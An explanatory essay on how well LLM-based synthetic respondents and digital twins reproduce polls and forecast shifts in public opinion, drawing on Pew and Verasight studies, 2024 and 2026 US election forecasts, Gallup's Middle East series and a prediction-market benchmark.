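The Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, Pew's president, Michael Dimock, concluded in an article that synthetic surveys "are not reliable substitutes for public opinion" (quoted in Bessette Pitney Text, *Why Polling Is Difficult This year*, 2026).

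In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The way researchers collect the answers can produce this error. Suppose 60% of older rural men would answer yes to a question. If a model gives each such man in the sample his most likely answer, all of them will answer yes. This is a serious fault in a forecast of shifts, because the missing 40% and the people who hesitated before answering are often the ones whose changes of opinion the forecaster wants to predict.

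Both findings were expected, because the Pew Research Center had already noted that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Pew, which conducts polls itself, regards interviewing people as the point of polling, but it accepts that AI may eventually imitate their answers better.

A benchmark poll must consist of human answers, but opt-in surveys, which anyone can join for small rewards, may now include answers from bots. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five bot accounts could make $30,000 a month from such surveys. On Pew's own panel, where each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, the same fraud would earn about $22. A synthetic poll could match a survey full of bots and look accurate without revealing anything about the public.

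### How a persona becomes a percentage

Verasight has published a digital-twin system in enough detail to follow from beginning to end. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe four experiments in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* In the last, they tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic ones. But it printed the full prompt and the error on every question, including those on which its system did well.

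The researchers began with 1,000 adult citizens from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which records age, sex, race, education, income and location. They added facts about each person's area, such as its median income and its 2020 vote. The census data contain nothing about a person's politics, so the researchers used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to train statistical models that predict party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits from the demographic and area data. They then assigned each synthetic person a predicted set of these traits.

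One of the resulting agents is a Black man between 45 and 64 in metropolitan South Carolina, with a high school education or less and a household income below $25,000. He is a very liberal independent who did not vote in 2024, feels worse off than a year ago and gets his news from television. The prompt presents these details as his answers in a background interview. It then instructs the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to answer sixteen questions as this participant, reasoning first from his party and ideology, then from his past vote, his demographics and his interest in the news. For each question, the model must give a probability for every possible answer.

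Finally, the researchers weighted the agents by raking, a standard polling method that adjusts the weights on one trait after another until the sample matches the population. An agent from an underrepresented group counts as more than one agent. The weights and probabilities below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a thousand agents.

| Agent | Weight | Chance of approving of the president | Weight × chance |
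|---|---|---|---|
| The man in South Carolina | 1.5 | 8% | 0.12 |
| A retired Republican in Ohio | 0.8 | 90% | 0.72 |
| A young independent in California | 1.2 | 30% | 0.36 |
| Total | 3.5 | | 1.20 |

The synthetic poll's approval figure is 1.20 / 3.5, or 34%. Without weights it would be 43%.

Real people contribute more to this result than the word "synthetic" suggests. Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000. In the prompt, they also tell the model to expect "don't know" 2% to 5% of the time on presidential approval and 18% to 35% of the time on obscure policies. When a question has three possible answers, they have therefore given the model a rough percentage for one of them.

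### Accurate on approval, much less so elsewhere

The system's mean absolute error over the sixteen questions was 6.6 points. It came within about 2 points on the two most familiar questions but missed by an average of 7.2 points on the other fourteen. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Question | Average miss per answer option |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would choose for Congress | 1.8 |
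| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Choosing between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

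For comparison, a random sample of 1,000 people has an average error of about 1.3 points when the true figure is near 45%. So the synthetic poll was nearly as accurate as a real poll of the same size on approval and congressional vote.

Because these misses are averages over answer options, the larger ones understate how many synthetic respondents would have to change their answer to match the real survey. The Venezuela question had five options, so its misses add up to 64 points. That total counts each misplaced respondent twice, once in the option that is too high and once in the option that is too low, so about 32 in every 100 would have to change their answer. On congressional vote, about 3 in 100 would.

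An earlier Verasight experiment covered 52 questions, most on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average miss was 14.5 points per option. With about six options per question, more than 40 in every 100 synthetic respondents would have had to change their answer to match the real poll. Guessing equal shares for every option can be more accurate. If people split 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 on a six-option question, that guess misses by 10.6 points on average.

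The system may have done well on approval because GPT-5.4 had memorized poll results. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, and its training text reported many of them. It could also have inferred approval from party. Morris and colleagues calculate that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in approval and congressional vote, so a model could predict approval from little more than how partisans feel about Trump.

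The other questions suggest that partisanship affects the synthetic poll's accuracy more than whether a topic is old or new. Statehood for Washington is an old question, but the poll's error on it was nearly twice its error on the recent military operation in Iran. People can judge a president's war by what they think of the president, whereas many have never thought about statehood. Sixteen questions are too few to settle this, but the pattern suggests that synthetic polls may be less accurate on subjects where the parties have not yet taken sides. Dimock gives the current example of data centres and AI, which have become prominent issues in American politics without fully dividing the public by party.

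The Venezuela question, the only one of the sixteen about attention, had the largest error. The strike took place after GPT-5.4's training. The question stated that American forces had bombed the country and captured its president, but the model still had to estimate how many people had followed the news. The failure suggests that a description of an event, even a dramatic one, is not enough for a model to estimate how widely people will notice it.

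Deliberately altered questions provide better evidence about memory. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched human ratings significantly less well, though the drop varied between models. This suggests that part of the agreement in earlier studies came from familiarity with the material. A new controversy will also be unfamiliar to the models, probably more so than the reworded scenarios.

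### Errors that cancel

A national figure can be accurate because large errors cancel out. In Verasight's first experiment, personas on GPT-4o-mini missed Trump's approval by only about four points, but the model misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved as approvers. If 55 people in 100 disapprove, that is 11 people. For the total to be off by only four, the model must also have misclassified about 7 approvers as disapprovers.

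The same thing happened between parties in the later system. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 nationally, because it pulled each party's answers towards an even split. Suppose 5% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans really approve of the president, while the synthetic figures are 19% and 78%. If the parties are equally large, the real total is 47.5% and the synthetic one 48.5%. A campaign relying on the synthetic figures would be wrong by only one point overall, but by 14 points for Democrats and 12 for Republicans.

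Verasight's twins thus made Democrats and Republicans too alike, whereas Pew's exaggerated differences between demographic groups. Verasight's result may be due to its use of separate models to predict each agent's party, ideology and past vote. This can produce too many odd combinations, such as liberal Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris, for whom mixed opinions from GPT-5.4 would be correct. Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of their overall error to the predicted attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That division is doubtful, because an error in the share of Republicans doesn't produce an equal error in opinion on tariffs.

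*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models shrank the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, so no single correction, such as halving every difference, would fix both errors. They also rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most, and were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

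Ratto found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This is a demanding baseline, because a synthetic pollster would not have the real survey's average. A model might correctly predict that young people are ten points more favourable than old people and still be less accurate than the baseline because it has the overall level wrong. But on this evidence, anyone who already has a national poll would estimate a particular group's opinion better by assuming that the group is average than by asking one of these models.

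Twins of particular people do worse still. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. The outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20. On a single question, a correlation of that size would mean that the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Giving the model people's earlier answers made it only modestly more accurate than giving it no personal information. The researchers list stereotyping and too little individuality among the twins' distortions.

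This result matters more for targeting individuals than for forecasting the public. A forecast of how a million people will react needs only the total, and twins that are nearly useless individually could still produce a good total if their errors were independent. Verasight's results show that the errors are not independent. When the researchers increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, whereas ten times as many respondents in a real poll would cut the sampling error by about two thirds.

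### Attempts to improve the method

Much of the more favourable evidence comes from changing how researchers ask the question. Gong and colleagues found that asking a model directly for the whole distribution of a group's answers usually comes closer to the real survey than adding up the answers of personas. One likely reason is that each persona has to choose one answer. A model may have learned that a group splits 60 to 40 but be unable to express this through twenty personas who each give their most likely answer. Verasight's later system partly avoids the problem by collecting probabilities from each agent. However, the direct method loses the main attraction of synthetic respondents, which is that a researcher can interview them, regroup them and examine who makes up the total.

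The average error also fell, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, when Morris and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reason step by step through each agent's profile before answering. Accuracy has not improved steadily with stronger models. In Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (2025), the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, so a poor choice of model can make a synthetic poll useless. The differences among recent models were small, however. GPT-5.4 did about as well as its smaller version, and combining GPT with Claude left the error almost unchanged, apparently because the two make similar mistakes.

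In another improvement, Morris and colleagues asked a model to research each topic and estimate the national result, then moved the agents' average halfway towards that estimate. Suppose three agents have a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of approving, for an average of 50%, and the model's direct estimate is 40%. The target average is then 45%. To reach it, the researchers convert each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), subtract the same amount from all three, and convert back. Subtracting 0.35 gives about 86%, 41% and 7%. The undecided agent moves by nine points and the committed ones by three or four, which is a reasonable guess about who changes their mind.

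This helped most on difficult questions about recent events. It also means that much of the forecast's information about the public comes from the direct estimate, and a model that researches a topic may find real polls on it.

Fine-tuning on survey answers might work better, but Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* mentions difficulties with this approach too. For a new event, someone would also have to survey real people first to get the training data.

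Researchers also have to make many small choices that should not affect the results. Changing only the order in which a prompt lists facts about respondents can move a national estimate by ten points or more. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one that best matches last year's polls may have picked one that matched by chance, and could find this out only from a later survey.

### From levels to shifts

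A system like Verasight's has no obvious way to detect a change in opinion. If the agents, the model and the question all stay the same, next month's synthetic poll will repeat this month's, apart from random variation. For approval, it then amounts to the persistence baseline with an extra error of about two points. Morris and colleagues' test didn't measure change either, because they compared the agents' answers with interviews pooled from ten surveys between May 2025 and March 2026. Pooling would average together a month in which Trump's approval fell and a month in which it recovered.

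The forecast changes only if the interview data or the model changes. New interviews could show that more people feel worse off or have left their party, but then real surveys have detected the shift, and the model only infers what else follows from it. A newer model may know more about recent events, but its answers may also change for reasons unrelated to the public, as ChatGPT's did over three months in Bisbee's study.

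Morris and colleagues tried to solve this by giving the agents the news, but it made the answers to most questions worse. The agents treated the briefing, and the national opinion they inferred from it, as instructions for how to answer, so those that should have disagreed about the news converged on the same view. It might work better to brief each agent through its own usual news sources and leave out what the public thinks. A model also needs to predict which people will ignore the news altogether, and the Venezuela result is not encouraging.

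Synthetic polls that are far off on the level of support could still forecast shifts well if their error stayed constant as opinion moved, because subtracting one poll from another would remove the error. But the tests of reworded questions and reordered prompts give little reason to expect a constant error.

When an event is entirely new, such as a war that began yesterday, forecasting a shift in opinion means estimating its first level, because there is no earlier poll to carry forward. Synthetic respondents would be most valuable here, in the days before real pollsters have results. Verasight's errors of 4.6 points on Iran and 12.8 on Venezuela suggest that they may give a usable first estimate of opinion when it follows party lines, but a poor estimate of how many people are paying attention. The fair comparison is with an experienced pollster's guess or the public's reaction to the most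 similar past event.

For subjects that pollsters already follow, a proper test would ask the same synthetic sample the same questions before each of a dozen monthly polls, keeping the model and prompt fixed and updating only the news. The researchers would score the predicted changes against a forecast of no change. They would need months with notable events and large real samples, since the margin of error on the difference between two ordinary polls is larger than most monthly changes.

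## Candidates' support in the 2024 and 2026 US elections

An election measures public opinion on a date fixed in advance, and nobody can look up the result beforehand. Language models should also be better suited to forecasting elections than many other questions of opinion, because they infer party preference better than most other views. In 2024 most states voted much as they had before, so a forecaster who relied on past results would have done well. By November 2026 opinion had moved so far that past results were a poor guide. Democrats led the national vote by 56.1% to 42.4% in the provisional count reported in *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026).

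### Asking about Harris and Trump every day

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. All the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from before July 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what models can do now.

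Parikh and colleagues used one of this dataset's questions, which asked models to predict how voters would rate each candidate in the exit poll. They compared the answers with five randomly chosen polls from between late July and late October. Nine configurations (each a model with or without internet access) gave usable answers about Kamala Harris, and all nine overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was that about 60% of voters would view her favourably, 10 to 15 points above the average of the five polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%.

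The errors on Donald Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10 points, and the models largely agreed with one another. Their estimates were too low compared with Quinnipiac's poll and too high compared with ABC's, although both pollsters did their interviews on the same five days in August. The two polls therefore differed by more than ten points, perhaps partly because Quinnipiac interviewed likely voters and ABC interviewed all adults. When polls differ this much, an error of 5 points means little, but an error of 20 or 30 points on Harris is still a clear failure.

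Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had more information about Trump, after a decade of heavy coverage, than about Harris, who had only just become the candidate. This fits the pattern in synthetic polls, which do best on the questions pollsters ask most often. But internet access made no consistent difference and mostly made the answers change more often. If the explanation were right, access should have helped, because Harris's current ratings were available online. Gemini 1.0 Pro with internet access was one of the two least biased configurations, but the offline version refused the question about Harris, so it is unclear whether access was the reason.

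The study provides less evidence on whether the models followed changes in favourability. Averaging the answers over the seven days around each poll did not remove the error on Harris, so bad timing was not the cause. Many models repeated the same answer for days and then jumped to another. On Trump, GPT-4o gave the same figure throughout, while Claude Sonnet with internet access changed its figure almost daily. Neither pattern looks like tracking of public opinion, but the five polls used different methods and populations, so they did not provide a reliable record of change to compare with the models' answers.

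Another difficulty is that the question asked about the exit poll in November, not about opinion on the day. Someone who expects Trump to end up at 45% should say 45% in both August and September, even if the polls shift in between, unless news changes that expectation. A constant answer may therefore be a reasonable forecast. A model without internet access cannot learn about new events, so its answers can change only by chance or because the developer has altered the system.

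Developers did seem to alter their systems. Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden jumps in the models' answers. Some matched announced updates, and others had no known cause. Their dataset includes questions whose answers should not have changed during the campaign, which can be used to check for such alterations. If a model's answers to those questions jump on the same day as its figure for Harris, the jump in her figure probably doesn't reflect a change in public opinion.

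Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues also inferred a prediction from their other answers. They asked each model to predict how all voters, Harris's voters and Trump's voters would answer the same exit-poll question. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 55% of all voters will say yes. If Harris's share of the vote is *s*, then 0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.55, so *s* is 0.5 and the race is a tie. If the same model predicts 30%, 80% and 58% on another question, *s* is 0.44 and Trump wins easily. The models' actual predictions were inconsistent in this way, implying a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others, so they did not reflect a single forecast of the election.

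### Calling the 2024 result

Two days before the 2024 election, Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024) posted a forecast of the result in *Matching-LLM*. They had GPT-4o vote in the role of 6,571 real people from a 2020 academic survey, added up the votes by state, and combined each state's total with its average vote in 2016 and 2020. The current version of the paper gives past results a weight of 82% and GPT-4o's votes 18%. The draft from before the election gave past results 80%, but the predicted winner of each state is the same with either weight.

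| Forecast | Trump's electoral votes | States called wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's voters alone | 319 | 8 |
| Past results alone | 291 | 2 |
| The mixture | 310 | 2 |
| Actual result | 312 | |

Much of the mixture's accuracy in coming within two electoral votes of the actual result was luck. GPT-4o's contribution moved Michigan and New Hampshire to Trump. The change in Michigan, worth 15 votes, corrected an error, but the change in New Hampshire, worth four, was a new error that happened to bring the total closer. GPT-4o's voters alone came within seven votes of the right total while wrongly giving Mississippi to Harris and Rhode Island to Trump.

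State vote shares are a better measure of what GPT-4o added. On the 2020 results, which Jiang and colleagues used to choose the weights, GPT-4o's voters had a root-mean-square error of 13.9 points, compared with 3.6 for past results alone. The best mixture, which gave past results 90% of the weight, had an error of 3.3 points. This small gain is partly automatic, because the best mixture for a set of results can't fit them worse than either source alone.

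Aaru, a synthetic-polling company, made the best-known commercial forecast of 2024. On 2 November it gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, and two days later it had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump won all four. It is hard to fault a forecast so close to 50% on one result, and its Brier score of 0.255 is almost the same as a 50% forecast would get. Co-founder Cameron Fink said the results were within the margin of error, but a margin of error measures the chance error in sampling people from a population, and Aaru drew no such sample.

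Aaru has since taken down its forecast page, and the clients it now mentions are mostly businesses. It does not seem to have published a forecast of the 2026 midterms that anyone could score. A report by Aaru and the consultancy EY gives two cases in which a synthetic estimate came closer than a survey to the real outcome, but neither estimate was made in advance.

Ben Warner, co-founder of the rival company Electric Twin, argues that academics' failures don't show that better-funded systems fail too. He has a point, since Electric Twin averages predictions from several models and prompts, which most academic studies don't do. Companies could settle this cheaply by publishing dated forecasts before an election. Warner himself doubts that other data would predict votes more accurately than asking people how they will vote.

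### Fourteen Senate races

The best public test so far is Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The company froze its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before election day, so the model could not have seen the results.

Verasight began with a post-stratification frame, a table of 21 million cells that estimates how many people of each type live in each state. The researchers adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 personas for each state and used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate each persona's chance of voting for each candidate. They added up these chances to get each state's forecast.

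The example of an invented state shows how sensitive this method is to people who have changed their minds. The first column of figures gives each group's share of this year's voters, and the others give the percentage of that group voting Democratic.

| Vote in 2024 | Share of voters | Synthetic forecast | Real vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 45% | 96% | 96% |
| Trump | 50% | 5% | 11% |
| Did not vote | 5% | 52% | 66% |
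| Everyone | 100% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The forecast has the Republican winning by 3.4 points, but the Democrat wins by 4. Six percent of Trump voters account for nearly all of that difference. The frame can supply the number of Trump voters in the state, but not how many of them have since turned against his party. An estimate of that shift has to come from GPT-6-sol or from the newer party figures.

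Verasight compared its forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| RMSE without the average error | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

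The squared RMSE is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. The synthetic forecasts had an RMSE of 8.3 and an average error of 5.7, so the standard deviation of their errors was √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6. The personas were therefore only slightly worse than the polls at judging which states would be better for Democrats than others. Their main weakness was underestimating how far the whole country had moved.

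With only 14 races, a difference of one winner is not meaningful. The average error is even weaker evidence, because whatever made Democrats do better than expected in one state probably did the same in the rest. The 14 races are therefore closer to one observation of the national error. In a year that moved towards the Republicans, the same system might lean the other way.

The comparison also uses the returns as of 5 November, two days after the vote. Democrats' national lead in the House vote was still growing a week later. If the Senate margins moved in the same direction, both forecasts were slightly more biased than the table shows.

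Verasight's commercial interest in human polling could have biased this report too. Eight days before the report came out, Verasight advertised that two national polls using its interviews had come within about 2 points of the House result, while the polling averages missed by more than 4. But the company had to commit to its synthetic forecasts before anyone knew the result, which leaves less room for bias than a backtest would. It could still have built a weaker system than a company that sells synthetic polls would have.

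Real polls also kept improving after Verasight froze its forecast. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) scored the final polls in six Senate races that analysts had rated as toss-ups. Democrats won all six. The New York Times and Siena missed the margin by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson, the worst of five pollsters, missed it by 7.15. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. These are average absolute errors on fewer races, so they can't be compared directly with Verasight's figures, but they show how much room there was to improve on the late-September averages.

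Jiang and colleagues also applied their method to the Senate, in a version of the paper from before the vote. They used two newer models, DeepSeek and GPT6-luna, with 31,341 profiles from a 2024 survey. Each model produced one forecast from its personas alone and another that combined them with the 2020 Senate results. All four forecasts gave the Republicans a majority of 51–49 or 52–48, but Democrats won the Senate 56–44. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that prediction markets put the chance of a Democratic majority at about three in four on the eve of the vote.

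In Texas, both models' personas chose the Democrat, who won, but the mixture's 82% weight on 2020 turned both forecasts Republican. The researchers had also assigned the special elections in Ohio and Florida to the Republicans without simulating them, and a Democrat won in Ohio. The weight suited 2024, when the past was a good guide, but it kept the 2026 forecast too close to past results. Nobody could have known in advance whether the past would be a good guide again without other evidence that opinion had moved.

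That evidence usually comes from polls. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots in October to read the polls and betting markets before forecasting, and all ten predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without those sources, six predicted that Republicans would keep it. The test was informal and used one answer from each chatbot, so it deserves little weight, but it fits the other results. When a model relies only on its training data, its forecast reflects the politics of that data, which for most of these chatbots showed Republicans winning.

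### Personas that read the news

A forecast of the 2026 House elections erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) designed personas to answer survey questions the way people do, drawing on research into how respondents understand a question, search their memory and arrive at a judgement. The personas had invented biographies and memories of important events, and went through these stages before saying whether they would vote and for whom. A statistical model then turned the answers into national and district estimates.

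The result was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic details gave a less Democratic result, so the additions moved the estimate toward the polling average and then well past it. Jonaitis and colleagues treat the 10-point gap as a sign of persistent left-wing bias.

The election result makes the personas' forecast look better. On the count that King reports, Democrats led by 13.7 points, so the personas overestimated the lead by 5 points and the polls underestimated it by 5. But the forecast is only one national figure from one week of simulated interviews. A system that always favours Democrats would also have looked good in a year when the polls underestimated them. To check for this bias, researchers would have to run the same system in a year when opinion moves towards the Republicans. They would need a future year, because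 the models' training data already includes the 2024 result.

Jonaitis and colleagues isolated the effect of news by randomly assigning some personas to form a judgement from news reports and others to rely on what they already "remembered". The uncertainty was large, but those with news favoured Democrats more, probably because the news in 2026 was bad for the governing party. King names the cost of living and the war with Iran as the main causes of the Republican defeat. A real Republican can dismiss an unfavourable report or never see it, but a persona has the report in its prompt, and the model tends to treat everything in a prompt as relevant.

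Morris and colleagues had a similar problem when a news briefing made their personas converge. If the House personas also reacted too uniformly, a model can use news to predict the direction of a shift in opinion but will tend to exaggerate its size. Researchers would then need to use past shifts to estimate how much to scale the reaction down.

### Groups too alike or too different

Verasight also compared its personas with subgroup figures from the CNN Voter Poll. The personas usually got the direction of the differences between demographic groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated the differences. The Pew Research Center's digital twins had overstated them.

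The way researchers collect answers could explain much of this. Suppose 65% of young voters and 45% of old voters are Democrats and the rest are Republicans. If 96% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans vote Democratic, the gap between young and old is 20 × (0.96 − 0.04), or 18.4 points. A cautious model might put each Democrat's chance of voting Democratic at 85% and each Republican's at 15%, which would shrink the gap to 14 points. If the personas had no party and gave only their most likely answers, the gap would be 100 points, because every young persona would vote Democratic and every old one Republican. Verasight collected probabilities, which makes it more likely that the gap is understated and rules out exaggerating it in this way.

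This explanation is incomplete. In Verasight's national test, which also collected probabilities, the personas made Democrats and Republicans too alike but had no such problem with Black voters, young people or college graduates. The questions may matter as much as the method. Groups differ widely in how they vote, but much less on many other subjects that pollsters ask about. A model that produces a moderate difference between groups on every question would understate the differences in voting and overstate those on the other subjects. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same personas the same questions twice, once for a single answer and once for probabilities.

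In the Senate test, the personas were least accurate for young people, independents who lean to neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. This matters for election forecasts because what these groups will do next is hardest to predict from their past behaviour. A system that predicts committed partisans well but these groups badly will look accurate until these groups act differently in an election.

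### A slow shift in sympathy

Pollsters ask about elections often, but they may ask which side people sympathise with only once a year, and those sympathies can take many years to change. Gallup's question on the Middle East is an example. These are the percentages of Americans who said they sympathised more with each side.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
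| Israelis | 64 | 59 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 54 | 51 | 46 | 36 |
| Palestinians | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 26 | 31 | 27 | 33 | 41 |

Repeating the previous year's figure for the Israelis gives a mean absolute error of 3.75 points from 2019 to 2026. Subtracting two points from it each year lowers the error to 2.5, for a MASE of 0.67, and gets the direction right in seven years out of eight. This rule uses no information about the Middle East, so a language model that only matched it would show very little forecasting skill. However, the rule was chosen with hindsight, since nobody in 2018 could have known that a long decline was starting. A fair baseline would be a trend re-estimated each year from the figures available at the time.

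A forecaster would have to know why such a trend exists to beat it. Part of any slow shift comes from generational replacement. If 2% of adults die each year, the same number of people turn 18, and the newcomers are 40 points less sympathetic to Israelis than those who died, the national figure would fall by 0.8 points a year, or about 6 points between 2018 and 2026. A synthetic sample could reproduce this part from updated census data. The actual fall was 28 points, so on these assumptions, more than three quarters of it came from people who changed their minds.

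Events probably caused much of that change. Sympathy for Israelis fell by 10 points in the five years to February 2023, and by 18 in the next three, after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza. A forecaster in early 2023 could not have predicted the war from American opinion, however well they understood it. A useful forecast would have been conditional, such as an estimate of how far sympathy for Israelis would fall if a long war killed many civilians. Even a conditional forecast could have got the timing wrong. Sympathy for Palestinians was lower in the first poll after the attack than a year earlier, and rose to new highs only in the next two polls, so a forecast of an immediate rise would have looked wrong in 2024 but right by 2026.

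No published study seems to have had a model forecast this series in advance. The closest is Daryani and colleagues' test on the World Values Survey, but it used shifts that had already happened. Everything in the table above has also already happened, and news organisations covered Gallup's results widely, so a backtest on them would largely measure what the model remembers.

A forward test would take years. With about 1,000 people in each poll, only the fall in 2026 was clearly larger than the noise in a single year's change, so one year's score is almost no evidence of forecasting skill. Forecasts five years ahead would give opinion time to move by more than the margin of error, but each series would then yield only two results in a decade. Researchers would need dozens of series on unrelated subjects, because one war or one president can shift answers to many related questions at once.

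## How beliefs move after news: prediction-market prices

Pollsters ask most questions too rarely to show how opinion responds to a particular piece of news, but prediction-market prices change daily on thousands of questions. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these prices to test directly how well models forecast shifts. In its benchmark, SWM-Bench, a model receives 16 days of a contract's price and some recent news, and has to predict the next day's price. The paper calls its own forecasting system the Social World Model. In robotics, a "world model" predicts how a robot's surroundings will change after it acts. The Social World Model predicts how a price will change after news.

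### How the system makes a forecast

The system starts from a belief state, which is the contract's question and its last 16 daily closing prices. A keyword search then supplies up to 30 candidate news events from the three days before the target price, as headlines and short descriptions. The list also includes a "no event" option for days when none of the news matters.

Two language models then do different jobs. Both are trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One, the attributor, gives each article and "no event" a weight for how likely it is to be what moves the price, and the weights add up to 1. The other takes one article at a time and estimates how far the price would move if that article were the cause. For "no event", Yu and colleagues fix the move at zero, since in an efficient market today's price is the best guess of tomorrow's. The forecast is

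last price + *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

where *w* is an article's weight and *m* is its expected move. Here is an invented example for a contract that pays $1 if a minister resigns by June and last traded at 40 cents, or 40%.

| Candidate | Weight | Expected move (points) | Weight × move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten party colleagues call for the minister to go | 0.50 | +12 | +6.0 |
| The prime minister expresses full confidence | 0.20 | −5 | −1.0 |
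| The minister opens a bridge | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0 |
| No event | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +5.0 |

The forecast is 45%. If the attributor had put 0.90 on "no event" and shrunk the other weights in proportion, the forecast would have been 40.7%, close to the persistence baseline. The weights express uncertainty about which single event matters, so the formula can't add the effects of several events. If two articles would each raise the price by 10 points and both matter, the forecast still rises by at most 10.

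Training the system requires examples of which article moved which price, but no such record exists. Yu and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, produce the labels with hindsight. Given the price history, the move that followed and one article, the model scores from 0 to 100 how likely the article is to have caused the move. The researchers convert each score to odds, give "no event" odds of 1, and divide each of these odds by their total to get weights. Articles scoring 90 and 20 have odds of 9 and 0.25, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.02, and "no event" gets 0.10. If ten articles each score 5, "no event" gets about 0.66.

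The attributor learns to reproduce these weights without access to the outcome. The other model learns to predict the actual price move from the articles that received credit. Price changes that the hindsight model credits to "no event" do not contribute to its training.

### Results against a forecast of no change

SWM-Bench contains 12,789 one-day price changes from 3,248 markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction exchanges. Yu and colleagues trained their system on those before 1 November 2025 and tested it on the 4,243 after that date. For MASE, they take the persistence baseline's error from the same test cases, so a score of 1 is exactly the break-even point. (Some versions take it from the training data, and then 1 is only roughly that point.)

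| All test cases | MASE, Polymarket | MASE, Kalshi | Right direction, Polymarket | Right direction, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, a neural network given only past prices | 0.994 | 1.174 | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 33.7% | 56.4% |
| Social World Model | 1.141 | 1.013 | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| Social World Model with hindsight weights | 0.980 | 0.915 | 11.3% | 18.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Yu and colleagues used without further training, beat the persistence baseline, a forecast of no change, by 1.5% on Polymarket and 0.3% on Kalshi. The average price change was about 4 points on Polymarket and 6 on Kalshi, so the gain was less than a tenth of a point on either exchange. Some of that gain may come from training data that covered part of the test period, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025, a month after the period began. The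 Social World Model did not have this advantage, because it is built on Qwen3-8B, which came out in April 2025. It did worse than the baseline on both exchanges.

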